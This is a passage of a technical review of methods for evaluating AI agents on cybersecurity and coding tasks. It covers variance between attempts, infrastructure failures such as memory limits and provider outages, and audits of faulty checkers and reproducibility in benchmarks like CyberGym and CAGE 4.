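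When both attempts succeeded, they nearly always exploited the same weakness. The researchers could check this in 44 of the 47 cases and found a match in 42, although the exploit programs varied a great deal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcomes, paths and costs as separate properties, and these results support that separation.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A tester who ran only one attempt would most likely have reported that the model couldn't finish. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But if both versions had the same 45% chance of finishing, their counts would still differ by three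 or more about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed AISI's second simulated network, which no model had completed before, and this is better evidence of improvement than the higher count.

GPT-5.5's results differ too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first result as 2 completions in 10, and AISI's later article gives 3 in 10. A difference of one success is too small to indicate a trend.

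Unlike some other cyber studies, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found generally low variance in its pilot experiments and settled on three attempts at each challenge. It tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges and gave partial credit for each stage a model reached. Partial credit probably reduces the variance, because an attempt that fails just before the flag loses only part of its score.

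### Retrying and reliability

Whether the variation is error depends on what the score is for. For a tester comparing two models, luck between attempts only makes it harder to tell which is better, but an attacker who can try again benefits from that luck.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, give two conditions for using pass@k with k above 1. The attacker must be able to tell when an attempt has worked, which is usually possible in hacking, and each attempt must start from the same conditions. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can restart as often as they like. But if a login page locks the account after several failures, later attempts no longer start from the same conditions. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for targets like this, where a larger k would overstate the risk.

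An attacker who can retry may get most of the benefit from a few attempts. In *Patch-to-PoC*, 63 of the 100 flaws were solved in the first two attempts. A third attempt at the remaining 37 solved one more, and further attempts solved none. If every flaw had had a 54% chance of being solved on each attempt, the third would have solved about 20 of those 37 on average.

Published values of k also differ widely. Wei and colleagues list k = 3 for Cybench, 5 for NYU CTF, 12 for OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A larger k alone can raise a model's score by many points. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) ran its own agents three times on each of 30 tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, but ran its Claude Code baseline only once because of the token cost. When the two success counts are compared, the extra attempts give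 its own agents an advantage unrelated to their design.

The ranking of models can be quite different on pass^k, which matters more for unattended work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20.

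These pass^20 figures are probably a little high. The paper estimates each task's success rate and raises it to the 20th power, so a task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.36 to the total. GPT-5.2's pass^20 was 11.75% by this method, but it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 attempts.

Even with only two attempts, the order of two models can depend on whether the metric requires one success or two. In *MobileCybench*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once (pass@2) on 19 of the 50 combinations and GPT-5.5 on 18, but GPT-5.5 succeeded twice (pass^2) on 12 and Sol on 10. These differences are too small to show which model is better, yet a paper could name either one as the leader by choosing which metric to report.

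Variation can also help defenders who use agents to look for weaknesses. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends merging the findings of several attempts at the same system and removing duplicates. An agent that finds different problems each time may be more useful than one with a better average that keeps finding the same ones. Nearly all the repeated successes in *MobileCybench* came from finding the same problems again, though each attempt could submit only one exploit, which left little room for variety.

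A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that the current model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently. Pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a retrained model would score, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against treating it as the score a model could reach with more training.

In defensive work, one bad attempt can matter more than the average. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes secure code on one run and vulnerable code on the next. It recommends reporting the worst result and the frequency of serious failures alongside the mean, because a company that deploys the vulnerable code gets no benefit from the secure version.

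## Failures caused by the environment and not the model

A model can write the right commands and still score 0 because its container runs out of memory or the model provider's servers are overloaded. The harness records the same 0 when a model pursues the wrong flaw until its budget runs out. To measure the model, testers have to find the infrastructure failures and decide how to score them. In one study below, that decision changes a model's score from 61% to 100%.

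### Where the failures arise

Infrastructure failures can come from eight sources: sandbox start-up, the sandbox's memory and processor limits, the target services, the network, tool time limits, the model provider, the harness, and anything left over from earlier attempts.

Some failures happen before the model's first command. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 general command-line tasks, and had to filter out errors that included sandbox crashes and set-up timeouts. A sandbox can also start without a working target. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of AI penetration-testing agents, excludes attempts in which a required service never started or a machine had none of the expected network ports open. Without a check for this, such an attempt looks as if the model searched and found nothing. Liu and colleagues'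 harness therefore monitors whether the targets are ready.

Data left over from an earlier attempt can help the next one. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran 400 attacks without clearing a scanning tool's stored results after each one, so 398 attempts could reuse earlier findings. Erdem estimates that this saved each attempt 5 to 30 seconds and did not change the number of steps. A stolen password left on the attacking machine could have helped far more.

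Other failures interrupt an attempt that has already started. For example, containers can exceed their memory limit, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how often this happens. Network connections can also fail. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 ten attempts at Dante, a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. Eight attempts ended with at most one flag because the connection dropped or a tool stopped responding. The paper reports the best attempt, which found 8 flags. Reporting the best attempt excludes the broken ones, but it also selects the luckiest of those that worked.

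Time limits on tools are less visible because they usually end a command rather than the whole attempt. Erdem's harness stopped any command after 300 seconds, and models often hit this limit when trying to copy an entire database. Slow replies from the provider are hard to see for the same reason. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked and defended machines in live contests, and rate limits on model calls delayed their moves. These delays could put an agent at a disadvantage without crashing its attempt.

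The harness can also be incompatible with the sandbox. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 containers lacked a small software package that Claude Code, one of the harnesses, needed to run. The AI company Z.ai fixed this and other problems with the environments, and reported that these fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

The share of attempts lost to infrastructure failures varies widely. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, lost none in its main evaluation and very few in its additional experiments.

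| Test | Attempts lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| *From Evidence to Action*, additional experiments | 0.5% (11 of 2,073) | runtime failures |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 with strict limits, Anthropic | 5.8% | mostly memory limits |
| Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues | about 27% | several |
| Erdem, Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | provider overload |
| Dante, Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% (8 of 10) | lost connections and stuck tools |

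The 27% figure pools several harnesses and providers, so it is not the crash rate of any single set-up. It also depends on a deliberately strict filter, which kept an attempt only if it had clearly ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. But even the 5.8% figure is larger than many gaps between models on a leaderboard.

### How memory limits change a score

Anthropic found the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processor time. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a maximum, and killed a container as soon as it went over. The leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which let containers exceed the amount temporarily.

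To see how much this mattered, Anthropic ran the whole test under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The table shows three of the settings.

| Limit, relative to the specification | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | about 2 points higher |
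| no limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

From the strictest setting to the loosest, errors fell by 5.3 points and the score rose by 6. Although these changes are similar in size, results at the intermediate setting show that only part of the gain came from attempts that no longer crashed.

Increasing headroom from 1× to 3× mainly removes crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the model was trying a wasteful approach that wasn't leading to a solution. With more memory, it reached a wrong answer instead of crashing.

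Above 3×, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the difference to approaches that generous memory makes possible, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test programs. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing standard data science tools. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics themselves with what is already there, and the limit doesn't affect them. Raising the memory limit therefore makes the test easier only for the first group, which can change which model scores higher.

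Anthropic doesn't report a separate significance test for the step above 3×, and the 2 unexplained points are a small difference between two noisy numbers. The 6-point gap between the extremes is much firmer, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Other Claude models showed a gap in the same direction.

The effect of extra memory depends on how much the tasks need. On SWE-bench, a software repair test, Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points. Neither SWE-bench nor Terminal-Bench is a security test, so the size of the effect on cyber tasks is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from a Terminal-Bench task that involves recovering the password of an encrypted archive. When Buchanan and colleagues raised its time and memory limits, the average success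 rate rose from 75.0% to 86.7%, though the change on any single task is partly due to chance.

### Two settings instead of one

Container software has separate settings for the memory it reserves for a container and the level at which it kills the container. Suppose a task specifies 2 GB. If both settings are 2 GB and a program needs 2.1 GB for half a second, the software kills the container and the attempt ends. If the reserve is 2 GB and the kill limit is 6 GB, the program survives the spike, but the model still can't use an approach that needs 20 GB.

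Raising both settings to 6 GB would also prevent the crash, but each machine could then hold only a third as many containers. If the limit is removed altogether, one container can use up the memory that other attempts on the same machine need.

Anthropic recommends publishing both numbers for each task and choosing the gap between them so that scores at the lower and upper settings differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, three times the specification met this standard. According to the reference list of Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's published score for Claude Opus 4.6 used this arrangement.

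The multiplier works well only if the specification is accurate. Terminal-Bench's contributors had set the limits from their own use of each task, and in several cases the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. For the revised version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues therefore measured what the reference solution and the checker needed, and raised any limit that was too tight to at least about 1.5 times that amount. This guarantees that a known solution fits, but a model may find a valid solution that uses more memory than the reference. Basing the reserve on measured use and the kill limit on how scores respond to headroom would address both problems.

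Until testers publish these settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points. On the smaller cyber tests, chance alone can produce larger gaps than that, so the memory setting adds to the doubt but is not the main source of it.

### Slow servers and time limits

When a test has a time limit, a slow server can cause an attempt to fail. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code.

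Buchanan and colleagues reran some of the models with up to 32 times the standard limit. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the test's own harness. Most of that gap disappeared under the extended limit, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. The gaps under the standard limit therefore mostly reflected how quickly each harness worked.

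The provider affects speed too. Anthropic's staff noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model replies more slowly when many people are using it. They have not measured this properly, so it is only a plausible suspicion. They suggest spreading attempts over different times and days to average out the effect. Limiting tokens or turns instead of time, as AISI and Irregular did, avoids most of the problem because waiting for a reply uses neither.

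An attempt that times out can also be scored on the work the model has already done. Buchanan and colleagues ran the checker on whatever the model had left behind when time ran out, and 11.8% of these attempts passed. This is less useful for a capture-the-flag task, since the flag is either there or not, but a checker that counts compromised machines could score timed-out attempts this way.

### An outage that looked like refusals

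The clearest example of a provider failure distorting a cyber result comes from Erdem's March 2026 test, in which four models each made 100 attempts at the same target. All four were older or smaller than the current leading models. The target had three weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection (which lets an attacker send instructions to the database behind a website), a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. The models had up to 25 steps, and the prompt named suitable tools and gave the order in which to proceed.

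| Model | SQL injection | Remote login | File server | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 83% | 98% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 42% | 79% | 25% |

Three of the models failed because of their own behavior. Qwen2.5-Coder marked the job finished too early in 52 attempts and quit within three steps in another 20. GPT-4o-mini stopped too early 21 times and ran out of steps 23 times. Gemini failed 15 times, stopping too early in 8 attempts and running out of steps in 7.

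Claude Sonnet 4 had no failures of this kind. In all 39 of its unsuccessful attempts, Anthropic's servers returned an overload error. This happened on 91 of 1,135 calls to the model (8%). Erdem's harness retried calls after rate-limit errors but not after overload errors, which it recorded as refusals. The harness reminded the model that the test was authorised if the overload error came in the first two steps, and ended the attempt if it came later.

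Erdem's first draft reported that Claude refused in 42% of attempts and treated this as a finding about AI safety. A later check of the logs showed that all 91 "refusals" contained the same server message. They also arrived in about half a second, whereas real replies from Claude took 2 to 5 seconds, so the model had probably never seen the requests. In one attempt, Claude had worked through four steps of the attack before the supposed refusal on the fifth. Erdem withdrew the 42% figure.

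The harness deleted and reran an attempt if every step had the label "unknown", a rule meant to catch a complete failure of the provider. This rule did not apply to the overloaded attempts because the harness had given their errors a different label.

The outage also created a false trend. Claude's SQL injection succeeded in 84% of the first 50 attempts and 54% of the second 50 because the servers became busier over the seven hours of testing. The other three models showed no such decline, and Claude completed several full-length attempts in a row once the overload had passed. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 500 times, so a significance test would have supported the wrong conclusion that the model had changed. Recording the time of each error is an easy way to catch this problem.

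### What the 39 attempts do to the result

Claude's score depends almost entirely on what the tester does with the interrupted attempts.

| Rule | Successes | Attempts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cut-off attempts as failures | 61 | 100 | 61% |
| Drop cut-off attempts | 61 | 61 | 100% |
| Drop every attempt that met an overload error | 58 | 58 | 100% |

With the first rule, Claude comes second to Gemini. With either of the others, it comes first.

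The last two rows differ because 42 attempts hit an overload error, and 3 of those still succeeded. Keeping these 3 while dropping the 39 that failed uses the outcome to decide which attempts count, whereas a fair rule has to treat successes and failures alike. Dropping only the failures makes no difference to the percentage here, but it would raise the score of a model that sometimes failed without any error.

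Claude's true success rate is between 61%, if all the interrupted attempts would have failed, and 100%, if all would have succeeded. It is probably close to 100%, since the model succeeded in all 58 attempts that ran without an error.

Erdem nevertheless presents Claude's lower success rates as differences between models, arguing that the outage didn't bias the rates because it had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. That argument would justify dropping the interrupted attempts, but not counting them as failures, which lowers Claude's success rate whatever caused the outage. The overload could account for the entire 23-point gap between Claude and Gemini on SQL injection.

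The comparison between models has other weaknesses. Claude ran at a temperature of 1.0 because Erdem's software did not set one, while the other three ran at 0.3. Claude and Qwen2.5-Coder attacked one machine, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another built from the same configuration. Qwen2.5-Coder was given its whole history, while the others were given only about the last five exchanges. The scanning tool's leftover results probably mattered less, since nearly every attempt had them. The study is also a preprint by a single author and covers one easy target. These weaknesses don't much affect the account of the outage, which is based on the logged error messages, and Erdem has published all 400 logs.

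### Why dropping attempts can mislead

Dropping interrupted attempts is safe only if the interruptions are unrelated to how the attempts would have ended. Even completely random errors can break this condition, because longer attempts make more calls, so they are more likely to be interrupted, and they may succeed at a different rate from shorter ones.

Suppose that, without any errors, 50 of 100 attempts would succeed after 10 calls to the model and the other 50 would fail after 40 calls. Each call has a 2% chance of an error that ends the attempt. A 10-call attempt then has a 0.98^10, or 82%, chance of finishing, and a 40-call attempt has a 0.98^40, or 45%, chance. About 41 successes and 22 failures remain. The true success rate is 50%, but dropping the interrupted attempts gives a score of 41/63, or 65%, and counting them as failures gives 41%.

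The bias is reversed if successful runs take longer than failed ones. Qwen2.5-Coder often gave up within three steps, so random errors would have removed few of those failures and a larger share of its long successes.

In Erdem's study, the length of an attempt probably had little influence on whether the outage ended it. The overload came in clusters, and 32 of the 39 cut-off attempts lasted only about three steps on average. An attempt that began during a cluster ended almost at once, regardless of what it would have done later. Errors occurring steadily over attempts that last hours would be more likely to cause the problem in the example.

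Dropping attempts can also change the mix of tasks. If a test contains both ten-minute and five-hour tasks, errors remove more attempts at the long ones. A score that pools the remaining attempts then gives extra weight to the short tasks, which are usually easier. Averaging within each task first, as for pass@1, prevents this unless a task loses all its attempts.

### Rules that testers use

For models affected by unstable provider connections or refusals, Liu and colleagues calculate success rates from completed attempts only. *Big Enough to Break Out* goes further, excluding attempts that ended in refusals, hit provider usage limits, or ran out of turns while the agent was still making progress. This fits its aim of measuring how well the agents reason, but it gives higher success rates than most tests would, because Cybench and most other tests count a slow agent's unfinished attempts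 as failures.

*RangeFactory* uses almost the opposite rule for these cases. It repeats calls that fail because of brief provider errors and reruns attempts that the infrastructure interrupted. It counts refusals, early exits and exhausted budgets as failures. Two papers could therefore correctly report very different success rates for the same agent on the same network. As with the refusals on Cybench, readers need to know the rule before comparing the scores.

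Retries also need a limit, because repeating an attempt when the agent gave a poor answer in a working environment would turn pass@1 into pass@k. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) repeats an attempt only if the infrastructure caused the failure. It also reports results with and without the retries, so readers can see how much the provider's reliability affected the scores.

If the harness waits and repeats only the failed call, retrying avoids the bias from long attempts, because the attempt continues from the same point and its length no longer matters. That would probably have saved most of Erdem's 39 attempts, provided the harness waited long enough for the overload to pass. Restarting an interrupted attempt from the beginning until one finishes is better than dropping it, because every task stays in the test, but long attempts are still more likely to be interrupted than short ones.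 In the example above, the finished attempts would again contain 65% successes instead of the true 50%.

Repeating a call to the model is usually harmless, but if the connection drops after a command has reached the target, sending the command again could change the target twice. *From Evidence to Action* retries a limited number of times after brief connection errors, but never automatically repeats an action with consequences. It also reports coverage, the share of planned attempts that received a score. Coverage was 99.5% in its additional experiments, so no rule for counting the 11 missing attempts could have changed the overall result much. When coverage is 61%, as it was for Claude in Erdem's study, that rule may affect the result more than the choice of model does.

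The tester should decide which errors qualify for a retry, how many retries each attempt gets and how to score an attempt that uses them all before looking at any results. Otherwise, people tend to check only the failed attempts for environment errors. They retry a failed attempt that had a slow connection without checking whether the successful attempts had one too.

### When the model breaks its own environment

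Some sandbox crashes come from the agent's commands and not from the infrastructure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the system DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents, gives several examples. In a task about exploiting a vulnerability, an agent ran attack commands in its own container instead of on a separate target machine, and crashed the kernel it was running on. Another agent caused a similar crash when its ordinary text search read a file that triggered a kernel bug.

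The harness could log a sandbox crash both when a model attacks the wrong machine and when it searches through files, but the two deserve different scores. Attacking the wrong machine is a serious mistake in a cyber test. Searching through files is normal behaviour, and a sound sandbox would not have crashed. If either crash also ended other attempts on the same machine, those attempts would clearly be infrastructure failures.

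*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate networks and servers, retries an attempt without scoring it if the failure occurs before the agent starts work. After that point, it scores every attempt and counts any damage the agent causes against the agent. An attempt gets 0 if the environment is too damaged for the checker to run. This rule stops an agent from gaining a second try by wrecking its environment, which matters in cyber tests because a clumsy attack can easily crash the target. Applied literally, the rule would also penalize the model for a provider outage halfway through an attempt. It would be fairer to also allow a retry when a provider error is logged.

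Sometimes researchers can't tell why an agent failed. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a few attempts in which an agent never got into its target, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the agent had made a mistake, the defence had worked or the agent had done nothing. Error messages don't always show the cause either. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), tool-use errors cause more than half of failed tasks in many agent tests, and many of those errors will be the agent's own badly formed commands.

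Testers can settle some of these cases by running the reference solution in the same sandbox straight after a suspicious failure. If the solution works, the target was probably working too. If it fails, the tester still has to check whether the model broke the target or the target never worked. Liu and colleagues' harness makes this easier by recording how each attempt ended, such as by completion, timeout, a failed login to the model provider or an exhausted step budget.

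### The same failures in a question set

The only environment failures that static question sets share with interactive tests are those of the model provider. The test harness can make these worse by scoring error messages as answers, as happened with GPT-5.4 on SecEval.

Failures in a question set are much cheaper to repair, however, because each question stands alone. If 8% of calls failed, as in Erdem's study, a set of 2,000 questions would lose 160 answers. Asking those questions again would cost about $5 with GPT-5.5, even with reasoning, and the other 1,840 answers would remain valid. In an interactive test with the same error rate, a 16-call attempt would have a 74% chance of at least one error if errors were independent. If the harness couldn't resume the attempt, the tester would have to pay for all of it again.

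## Whether another team can obtain the same result

Even if no attempt crashes, a second team can get a different score because its copy of the test differs in some detail that nobody wrote down. An interactive test has many more parts that have to match than a static question set, which *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes as little more than examples, prompts and labels.

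### What the second team needs

| | Question set | Interactive test |
|---|---|---|
| Items | questions | task files, including the target software |
| Scoring | answer key and parser | checker and reference solution |
| Presentation | prompt | prompt, harness and tools |
| Software | a short script | container images, or exact package versions |
| Limits | reply length | tokens, turns, time, memory and network access |
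| Model | exact version and sampling settings | exact version and sampling settings |
| Records | replies | commands, outputs, errors and the final state of the target |

For a question set, the questions, key, prompt and parser are nearly enough, and published replies let other teams check the scoring as well.

A team can keep a copy of an open model, but a hosted model is available only as long as the provider offers it. After that, nobody can repeat a test run on it, and other teams can only check the records of earlier runs.

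A model's score can depend on the harness, which is easy to overlook. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same 82 difficult tasks in two harnesses. It solved 28.0% in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a difference of seven tasks. With one attempt per task, some of that gap may be luck, but a second team that knew only the model and the task list could not tell which score to expect.

### Private test sets

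AISI and Irregular keep their task collections private, so developers can't train on the tasks and models can't look up the solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that contamination was one of the problems that made SWE-bench Verified, a public test, uninformative about software development skills. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that found many agent tests lack a proper hidden portion, which encourages shortcuts that work only on the test itself.

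Keeping tasks private has the disadvantage that outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software work, were broken. It could do this because it had the instructions, the tests and the reference solutions. Nobody outside AISI can make a similar estimate for its 71 capture-the-flag tasks. AISI may well have checked them carefully, but readers can't confirm that.

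The owner of a private test could let outsiders check part of it by publishing a random sample of the tasks, releasing old tasks when it replaces them, or letting an independent team inspect the whole set under a confidentiality agreement. A published sample lets other teams check the quality of the tasks and the checker, but not the score.

### A crash from the wrong flaw

CyberGym's tasks are public, and a November 2026 audit of them found problems that could go unnoticed in a private test. Each of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks is based on a real flaw in open-source software. In the main version of the test, the model receives a description of the flaw and the vulnerable program's source code, and must produce an input file that triggers the flaw.

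The checker runs this file on the vulnerable version and on a fixed version that the model never sees, and passes it if only the vulnerable version crashes. This check takes little compute and needs no human judgement, but it doesn't identify which flaw caused the crash. If the two versions differ by more than one repair, a file that triggers any of the repaired flaws can pass.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found a case where the checker recorded a success even though the model had found a real flaw other than the one in the task. The task used HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text, and the intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3 submitted a file without any such table, which crashed a different part of the library. The fixed version of the library happened to include a repair for that flaw too, so it didn't crash, and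 the submission passed.

Ding and Wu checked one complete GLM-5.3 sweep, in which 1,286 files passed, for similar cases. They counted a crash as the intended flaw if its type and the three functions nearest the crash matched those in the task's reference crash report. For most other crashes, a second language model read both crash reports and the source code and judged whether the cause was the same. They judged that 1,187 of the passing files triggered the intended flaw and 89 triggered another one. The other 10 produced no usable crash report, so their cause remained unknown. Not counting these 99 files as passes lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

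Mistaken verdicts could explain part of this difference, because different flaws can cause crashes in the same functions and the second model can misjudge a cause in either direction. Nobody has independently validated the verdicts, so their error rate is unknown and the 78.8% is provisional. Random variation between attempts can't explain the difference, because both rates come from the same files.

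Teams may also disagree about which flaw is the intended one. Ding and Wu use the flaw in the reference crash report, which the model doesn't see. If the description also fits another flaw, a model that triggers the other flaw has arguably done what the task asked.

### Tasks whose materials disagree

Ding and Wu also checked whether each task's description, repair, program versions and reference crash report referred to the same flaw. They found inconsistencies in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%). The last column of the table counts only passes that they judged to have triggered the intended flaw.

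| Materials | Tasks | Official pass rate | Pass rate for the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| A flaw that fits the description remains in the fixed version | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and repair both concern another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Misleading description | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Unrelated repair listed | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |

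The 110 tasks in the third row show the largest drop. A model that follows the description in those tasks may trigger the wrong flaw, though Ding and Wu didn't examine the attempts to confirm this. Correcting the materials wouldn't solve the whole problem, because 39 of the 89 wrong-flaw passes came from tasks with no inconsistency.

The checker can also reject a correct answer. In a task based on rawspeed, a library for decoding photographs, the developers added a missing check to one of two similar branches of code and left the other unchanged. GLM-5.3's file crashed the vulnerable version in the right place, but it also crashed the fixed version and scored 0. Across the sweep, the checker rejected 20 files that appeared to trigger the intended flaw, because they also crashed the fixed version.

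The count of 338 is better supported than the verdicts on the crashes. A language model assessed every task twice, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which its two assessments differed. Reviewers then checked 90 of the other tasks without seeing the earlier labels. They changed two labels, both on tasks the model had wrongly marked as inconsistent. They found no missed inconsistencies in the 40 sampled tasks that had been marked clean, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 7.5%.

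### Commands that never ran

CAGE Challenge 4 (CAGE 4) tests defenders instead of attackers. Five agents protect a simulated company network against a scripted attacker over a 500-step episode. The defenders are programs trained by trial and error in the simulator, not language models. They lose points when, for example, the attack disrupts users' work, so a score closer to zero is better.

In another November 2026 audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski reran the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison. KEEP scored −191.34, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, against −129.53. They had to build a separate container for each defender and find the right version of a package that neither defender's published code specified. Without it, a library that both defenders need would not load.

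They also found that the official evaluation script fixed the random seed of the simulated network but not that of the defender, which chooses its actions partly at random. Running the same command twice gave −196.5 and then −181. After they fixed both seeds for KEEP, two different machines produced the same result to the last printed digit. Customers of a hosted language model usually can't reproduce results this exactly.

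A score that another team can reproduce may still not measure what readers think it does. In CAGE 4, restoring a compromised machine keeps an agent busy for five steps. If the agent receives another command while it is busy, the simulator discards that command without an error message. The agent loses a point for each restore command, even if the simulator discards it. The simulator's maintainers say that discarding commands is intended, but the documented observations don't show whether an agent is busy, and the published reward tables don't list the one-point penalty.

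KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their code checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41 on the same 100 episodes. The simulator executed the same actions in both cases, so the defender protected the network equally well. The entire difference of 145.98 points came from penalties for restore commands that never ran. Switching off KEEP's check lowered its score by 99.58 points. A new defender built from the documentation alone could lose a similar number of points for the same reason.

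The standard record makes discarded commands hard to discover. It shows the action each agent executed, so a discarded command appears as "Sleep", and it gives the reward only for the whole episode. Rice and colleagues had to record both the commands sent and the actions executed to find the problem.

### A hundred episodes that are not all different

Rice and colleagues found another fault in KEEP's own copy of the evaluation script, which can run episodes in parallel. The script creates one simulated network for each parallel worker and then reuses copies of those networks. With 12 workers, 100 episodes contain at most 12 different scenarios, each repeated eight or nine times. If the tester supplies a random seed, all 100 episodes use the same scenario. Rice and colleagues know of no published score produced this way.

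Their measurements make it possible to estimate how much information such a run loses. KEEP's results vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 21 points. Within a scenario, they vary by about 59 points because of the defender's own random choices. The standard error of the average over 100 episodes is then

√(21² / number of scenarios + 59² / 100)

| Different scenarios in 100 episodes | Standard error | Equivalent number of different episodes |
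|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 100 |
| 12 | 8.5 points | about 55 |
| 1 | about 22 points | about 8 |

With 12 scenarios, the effective sample is a little over half its apparent size. Most of the variation comes from the defender's choices, which differ each time, so the loss is limited. The same fault would lose much more information in a test where scenarios vary more than the defender's choices do. An error bar calculated from the 100 results as if they were independent would be too narrow.

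### Moving a test to another harness

A second team often wants to run a test in its own harness, so it has to rewrite the connections between the tasks, the sandbox and the model. Harbor, the software that Shi and colleagues work with, reduces this work by giving every test the same format, in which a task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. Connecting 22 agents to 80 tests one pair at a time would take 1,760 integrations, but a shared format reduces this to 102, one for each agent and each test.

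To check a converted test, Shi and colleagues run the same agent and model several times on the original and the new version, then compare the average scores. Automated and human reviewers also examine the code. These checks should catch a conversion that changes many results. But variation between runs can hide a fault that affects only a few tasks, and a fault in the original test will appear in both versions.

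These checks apparently missed at least one conversion fault. In four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark that runs in a simulated environment, the checker waited for events that the converted version never triggered, so every attempt timed out regardless of what the agent did.

Shi and colleagues selected difficult tasks from more than 6,600 candidates and found that roughly a third of the hardest tasks they considered were broken. This rate doesn't apply to all agent tests, because a task that nobody can solve looks extremely difficult and so is more likely to end up in this group. Still, the last few unsolved tasks in a test are poor evidence of what models can't do.

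Other faults came from checkers that required details missing from the instructions. One SWE-Bench Pro task required specific web page labels and log message wording. In CRustBench, which tests translation of code into the programming language Rust, a correct translation failed if its function interfaces differed from those in the reference solution.

OpenAI found the same fault when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, along with instructions that were misleading or left out requirements, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Its agent-assisted review marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and experienced software engineers marked 34.1%. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would therefore score about 70%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. They must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because the models guessed or remembered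 the missing details.

None of these examples is a security task, but the HarfBuzz and rawspeed cases show that security checkers can also accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones.

### What a reference solution can show

Running the reference solution is the cheapest way for a second team to check that its installation of a test works. If the solution fails, the team knows something is wrong before paying for any model attempts.

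A successful run can't show that the checker accepts other correct answers or rejects wrong ones. The CRustBench reference solution would pass every time because the checker's required interface came from it, but a correct answer with a different interface could fail. The HarfBuzz checker would pass a file that triggers the intended flaw, but it also passes GLM-5.3's file, which triggers a different flaw.

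Builders therefore need to try several solutions with each checker:

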